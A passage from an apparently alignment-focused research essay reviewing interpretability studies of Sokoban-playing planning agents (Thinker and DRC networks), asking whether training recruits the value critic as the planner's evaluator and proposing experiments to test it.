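The shard-theory argument doesn't rule out training connecting a search process to the critic. If the covariance between using the critic's scores and getting reward is positive, training strengthens that use along with the other computations that lead to reward. The argument does give a reason to expect direct habits by default, since they can improve before the agent has a useful world model.

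It is also unclear what an agent with a recruited critic would pursue. *Alignment allows "nonrobust" decision-influences and doesn't require robust grading*, an essay on shard theory, argues that an agent's values can direct its planning without being the target of that planning. On this view, an agent that can think about its own thinking would tend to avoid plans that exploit errors in its values.

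In the one-step search, a small w would produce something similar, because the agent's habits would still limit the critic's influence. A large w would bring the critic's score closer to being the agent's objective.

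## What learned planners use as their evaluator

By examining the internals of at least one trained agent that plans, researchers have learned a good deal about how it scores its plans. If training tends to recruit a ready-made critic, that agent's evaluator should be the critic's value circuit or something derived from it. The evidence so far suggests that the same activity that represents the plans also does most of the scoring.

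### Planners that receive an evaluator

Some systems fall between external search and search learned entirely through training. In these systems, people supply several of the parts, and the agent learns how to use them.

MCTSnets (2018) is a network whose structure mirrors a search tree. *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (Guez, Mirza and colleagues, 2019) reports that it learned to play Sokoban by imitating an expert's moves and solved 84% of levels. Because it didn't learn from reward, we can learn little from its success about critics that predict returns.

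*Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023) uses reinforcement learning to train an agent to direct its own search. Before every real move, the agent typically takes 19 imaginary steps in a learned world model. At each step, it picks an action to try, then either continues from the predicted state or returns to the real current state. Imaginary steps earn no reward, so training reinforces a way of searching only if it leads to better real moves.

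The agent doesn't have to work out how good an imagined state is. The world model comes with a *base policy* and a value function v̂ for that policy. For a branch of n imagined states, Thinker calculates

g = r̂₁ + γr̂₂ + … + γ^(n−1)·r̂ₙ + γⁿ·v̂(ŝₙ)

where the r̂ terms are predicted rewards and ŝₙ is the last state in the branch. For each action, the agent receives the average and the maximum of g over the states it has explored through that action, plus a count of its visits.

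These figures are ready-made scores, like u(a) in the one-step search from the opening section. The agent still has to learn the weight w that connects the scores to its choices, but it receives the scores as inputs in a fixed format, so it doesn't need to get an imagined state to a value circuit.

After 50 million frames of Sokoban, the agent solved 94.5% of levels, compared with 56.7% for the same learning algorithm without the world model. The second version lacked the predicted states, the values and the extra steps, so the comparison doesn't measure what the values contributed. Chung and colleagues point out that IBP, an earlier system in which an agent learned to use a model, had neither predicted values nor predicted policies. They call these "crucial" in complex environments, but that claim is about the two together.

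They also tried giving the agent an extra reward for finding branches with a high g. This reward only slightly sped up the start of training, so the game's own rewards were enough to teach the agent to use its search.

Thinker is therefore good evidence that ordinary reinforcement learning can teach an agent to base its choices on value estimates it can easily access. It is weaker evidence for the critic proposal, because people built that access and because the estimates come from the base policy's value function, which is separate from any critic that trains the searching agent.

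### A planner that training built

Guez and colleagues built their Sokoban agent without any of the parts that Thinker supplies. They called its architecture *Deep Repeated ConvLSTM* (DRC), and both Sokoban networks described in the opening section are versions of it.

The network's memory has the same layout as the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square. Each of the 32 numbers, taken across all squares, forms a *channel*, so the three layers have 96 channels in total. A layer updates each square mainly from that square and its immediate neighbors. The three layers run in order three times before each move, and each pass through them is a *tick*. The top layer's output feeds back into the bottom layer at the next tick, and the memory carries over from one move to the next.

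After the last tick, a layer of 256 units combines the top layer's memory into a set of features. Two separate heads then calculate the action probabilities and the value. Training uses IMPALA, an actor-critic algorithm, with the critic as the baseline.

DRC solved 99% of ordinary test levels after a billion steps of training. I2A, an agent with an explicit world model, solved 84%, and a large feedforward network solved 96%. When Guez and colleagues increased the number of boxes from four to seven, DRC's success rate fell by only 3.5%.

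Trained agents solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when they were made to stand still for up to ten steps at the start, even though they learned nothing new about the board during this time. A simpler recurrent network without the board-shaped memory did not improve.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained their own DRC and found a similar effect. Six extra steps raised its success rate from 76.6% to 81.3% on medium levels and from 42.8% to 49.7% on hard ones. When it failed a level that it could solve with the extra steps, it had pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early.

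The agent had also learned to give itself more time to think. It sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although each step reduced its reward by 0.1. Giving the agent six idle steps at the start of a level eliminated about 75% of these early circles. The previous section suggested that an agent might use the value of its current state to decide how long to think. Circling is a natural place to look for that connection, but the 2024 study doesn't establish what triggers it.

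Behavior alone can't show whether this agent uses its critic, because of the bootstrapping problem described in the previous section. The 2024 study used a λ of 0.5, so the training targets depended heavily on the critic's later estimates.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, or "never" if no push would follow. They trained similar probes for the agent's own movements. Each probe had 160 weights and used only the activity at a single square, so it could do little to work out a plan by itself.

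They then designed levels with a short route and a long one. To steer the agent, they added the probe's "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a directional pattern at the start of the long one. The agent walked the long route in 90% to 99% of levels, depending on which layer they changed, and pushed a box along it in 56% to 81%. Patterns from untrained probes succeeded in 28% to 34% of levels for walking and 4% to 32% for pushing.

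The agent was following a plan that an accurate critic would have scored lower than the short route. However, Bush and colleagues reapplied the "never" pattern at every step, which could have overridden any evaluator that favored the short route. In the 2024 study, the network usually returned to a better plan after a similar intervention stopped, so something in the network evidently favors good plans over bad ones.

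The 2024 study defines search as generating several plans, predicting their outcomes and selecting the one with the highest value. It found no sign of separate values for competing plans in the network. The number of thinking steps a level needed also bore little relation to the number of positions that A*, a standard search algorithm, had to examine. The study concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not search in this sense.

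### Plans stored in single channels

Taufeeque and colleagues later studied the circuits of the same network and found that individual channels represent the plan directly, so researchers don't need probes to see it. Each box-movement channel has a direction. If a "right" channel is strongly active at a square, a box that reaches that square will move right.

There are 20 of these channels, plus 10 for the agent's movements and 29 that combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call all 59 *path channels*. Some represent moves in roughly the next 10 steps, and others moves 10 to 50 steps away. This lets the network plan to push two boxes through the same square in different directions at different times.

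Of the other 37 channels, 8 turn the plan into the next action, 8 mark objects such as targets, and 21 have no clear meaning.

To test whether the path channels store the plan, Taufeeque and colleagues erased each chosen channel's memory at every step and recalculated its activity from the previous observation alone. The channel could still contribute to short-term calculations but could no longer carry information from one step to the next.

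| Channels with erased memory | Drop in solve rate |
|---|---|
| All 59 path channels | 57.6% |
| 37 path channels, chosen at random | 41.3% |
| All 37 other channels | 10.5% |

Erasing 59 channels might do more damage than erasing 37, whatever they contain, so the middle row compares equal numbers. Erasing path channels still did about four times as much harm.

They also edited channels to change the action the agent was about to take. The table shows how often this worked, with the probes from the 2024 study for comparison.

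| What the researchers edited | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Channels that spread the next action across the board | 99.7% |
| Channels that mark the next action at the agent's square | 98.9% |
| Box- and agent-movement channels | 88.1% |
| Box-movement channels only | 86.3% |
| Agent-movement channels only | 53.2% |
| Probe for box movement | 82.5% |
| Probe for agent movement | 20.7% |

The results in the first two rows are unsurprising, since those channels only pass on a decision the network has already made. The result for box-movement channels is more informative because they hold the plan itself. Agent-movement channels scored lower partly because they affect the choice only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included steps when it was pushing one.

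### How a route grows and fails

The connections between path channels explain how the network builds a plan:

1. Filters detect the boxes, the targets and the agent, and activate a few path squares next to them.
2. Small grids of weights, called *extension kernels*, spread this activity one square at a time. Routes grow forward from boxes and backward from targets until they meet.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity in the path channels. The same kernels spread it back along the route, which weakens the moves that led there.
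4. If two directions compete at the same square, each inhibits the other and the stronger one suppresses the weaker. This is the *winner-takes-all* mechanism.

The kernels that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so a route tends to go straight until something blocks it.

A toy version shows how negative activity can erase a route. Suppose each square on a route has an activity of 1, and the route ends at a wall with an activity fixed at −3. In each round, every square adds half the activity of the next square along, and its total is limited to between −1 and 1. After one round, the last square before the wall falls to 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. After two rounds it is at −1, and the square before it is at 0.75. Two more rounds take that square to −0.25. The negative activity gradually spreads back to a junction, where a different direction can take over.

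In a 20-by-20 level, Taufeeque and colleagues saw the network's plan grow backward from a target, go straight past a junction and eventually hit a wall. Negative activity then spread back to the junction, and the plan took the other branch and reached the box. When they forced the activity at the wall to be positive, the plan went straight through it.

They repeated this intervention across 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had suddenly weakened next to a square with negative activity. Making that activity positive prevented the weakening in 85.1% of cases for long-term channels and 48.9% for short-term ones. They expected a lower figure for short-term channels because negative activity there also helps select between directions and avoid moves that would make the level unsolvable.

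One test of the winner-takes-all mechanism used a level with two equally good routes. Normally, one route became slightly stronger and suppressed the other within a couple of steps. When the connections between the "down" and "right" channels were removed, both routes stayed active.

The wall experiment comes close to the recruitment test proposed in the opening section. The plans changed in response to a signal from the obstacles and the path channels, not from the value head.

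### An evaluator that doesn't count steps

Taufeeque and colleagues think that the path channels resemble a Q-function, which scores an action in a given state. Targets provide positive activity and obstacles negative activity, and both spread along possible routes. The winner-takes-all mechanism then favors the move with the higher total. On this view, the network has no separate evaluator because the strength of a plan is also its score.

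This score differs from the return the agent is trained to maximize. The agent loses 0.1 for every step, so a function that predicted return would give longer routes lower scores. (Guez and colleagues report a smaller penalty of 0.01 for the original agent.) Taufeeque and colleagues tested this by giving the network two partly finished routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Each needed two more squares. The network chose the longer route, although its six extra squares would add at least 0.6 in penalties and delay the reward for finishing.

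When the starting point was changed so that the longer route needed three more squares and the shorter one needed two, the network chose the shorter route. The choice apparently depended on how soon and how strongly a route connected. Routes normally start growing at the same time, so short ones tend to connect first, and the network can favor them without a score that counts steps.

This test is clever, but it uses one specially designed level and an artificial starting state. Activity in the path channels also fades over long distances. On a 40-by-40 board, plans faded out after 10 to 15 squares, and Taufeeque and colleagues had to strengthen the network's recurrent weights to extend them. So length weakens a plan on large boards, even if the effect is small at the size used in training.

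It is also debatable whether the path channels evaluate plans in the full sense. Most of the evidence is about whether a route is possible. A system could reject routes that hit walls and pick whichever remaining one connected first, without estimating how good any of them was. Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the network is a mesa-optimizer with a learned value function. The 2024 study, by several of the same researchers, was much more cautious. The circuit study has better evidence that alternative routes coexist and compete, but part of the disagreement is about what should count as a value.

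The circuit account also doesn't rule out another evaluator. It explains how the network finds a route for one box, but not how it selects which box to move or when to switch between boxes. Those choices can make a level unsolvable, so an estimate of the return for the whole board would be particularly useful there. However, the 2024 study describes a level in which the agent keeps trying to push two boxes onto the same target. One would expect this kind of mistake if the network scored each route separately without checking whether the routes worked together.

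Taufeeque and colleagues found path channels and extension kernels in four other DRC networks trained from different random starting weights, and most of these also had the winner-takes-all pattern. The mechanism is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. However, the networks' board-shaped memory may strongly favor this mechanism, because squares that are neighbors on the board are also neighbors in the network, so activity can spread between them. Many other problems have no such spatial layout. The 2024 study also found a plan in a feedforward network, but researchers haven't worked out what evaluates it.

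### What the critic seems to calculate

The path channels may score the plan, but that leaves open where the critic gets its estimate. The 2024 study trained linear probes to predict the critic's output from the network's memory and measured how much of the variation in that output each probe explained.

| What the probe could use | Variation explained, depending on layer |
|---|---|
| Activity at every square | 97.7% to 99.7% |
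| Each channel's average over the board | 95.2% to 99.5% |
| Activity at a single square | 41.0% to 79.2% |

Averaging over the board discards the location of the activity but preserves its total. A channel with an activity of 1 at 25 of 100 squares and 0 elsewhere has an average of 0.25. The second probe did almost as well as the first, so nearly all of the critic's output depends on totals. The researchers think the probes were probably counting the squares the agent would step on. They also looked for signs that the single-square probe showed the values of different plans, and found none.

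A count of this kind would predict return well. Finishing the level gives a reward of 10, each step gives −0.1, and γ is 0.97. For an agent that will finish, the value is about 6.7 with 10 steps left and about 2.1 with 30, leaving out the smaller rewards for individual boxes. Three-quarters of this difference comes from discounting the final reward, and the rest comes from the step penalty.

The circuit study similarly suggests that the critic "likely counts how many squares are active in the path channels." If so, the critic depends on the planner for its estimate, whereas the proposal requires the planner to use the critic to score its options.

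The researchers are right to say "likely", because the probes show that a count could reproduce the critic's output, but not that the critic calculates one. A direct test would be to add a detour to the stored plan and check whether the critic's estimate falls.

The critic also can't rely on a count alone. If the last box is one push from its target, the value is about 11. If that box is stuck in a corner, the agent can only collect penalties until time runs out, and the value may be as low as −3. Both boards could have very little activity in the box-movement channels. The critic presumably combines the plan with other information, such as the channels that mark unsolved boxes and targets. The circuit study also mentions one square in a top-layer channel that may track either value or elapsed time, but it describes that channel as unclear.

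The architecture provides stronger evidence that the planner doesn't use the critic's final output. The layer of 256 units and the two heads run after the last tick, and nothing flows from them back into the path channels, so any value computed there comes too late to guide the plan. These layers contain about 0.8 million of the network's 1.29 million weights.

In the 2024 study, the researchers even replaced this part of the network with small probes that turned the top layer's activity directly into actions, so that the agent could play on boards of any size. The altered agent had no value head, but it still solved many levels, some of them three to four times larger in area than the boards it had trained on.

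### Whether the critic helped to build the planner

The evidence about the circuit comes mainly from a finished network, so it doesn't rule out an earlier contribution from the critic. During training, the value loss also changed the recurrent layers that contain the path channels. To predict return, the critic needed information about how far the boxes were from the targets and whether anything was in the way. Training the critic might therefore have led the network to develop activity that spread outward from targets, which the actor might then have started using to choose moves. The path channels would feed the critic in the finished network whether or not the critic had helped to create them.

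The order in which the parts developed would help to settle this. Taufeeque and colleagues measured the winner-takes-all mechanism in saved copies of the network using

(self − cross) / (|self| + |cross|)

where "self" is the average weight from a direction's channels to themselves and "cross" is the average weight between different directions. The measure is 1 when each direction reinforces itself and inhibits the others. It stayed near −1 for the first 10 million steps and reached 1 at 19 million, less than 1% of the way through training. The weights later grew larger, but the pattern stayed the same.

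Other signs of planning appeared at about the same stage. Bush and colleagues found a link between accurate plans and the benefit of extra thinking time over the first 50 million steps. In the 2024 study, most of the benefit of extra thinking time appeared within 70 million steps. The original DRC also became skilled at the game early, solving 80% of ordinary levels after 20 million steps.

The critic therefore had a little time to learn before the winner-takes-all mechanism formed. Each training update in the 2024 study used 5,120 steps, so 10 million steps is about 2,000 updates. Some of the language-model critics described earlier became fairly accurate within a few hundred updates, although their task was very different. An early Sokoban critic may also have learned little that could help a planner. If the agent hardly ever finishes a level, an accurate critic gives almost every position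 a low value, and these values contain little information about which route leads to a target.

These studies track the plans, the weights, the solve rate and the benefit of extra thinking over training, but not the critic's accuracy, which the existence condition requires. They therefore can't show whether a useful value estimate came before the plans.

Even an accurate early critic would not prove that the planner used the critic's features. To test this, researchers could retrain DRC while preventing the value loss from changing the recurrent layers, as Cobbe and colleagues did for part of the training of their single-network agent. The critic would still supply a baseline, but it could no longer shape the path channels. If the same planning mechanism still appeared at around 19 million steps, the critic's features were probably not needed to build it. A long delay would suggest that they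 had helped, although learning to predict value might also have improved the network's features more generally.
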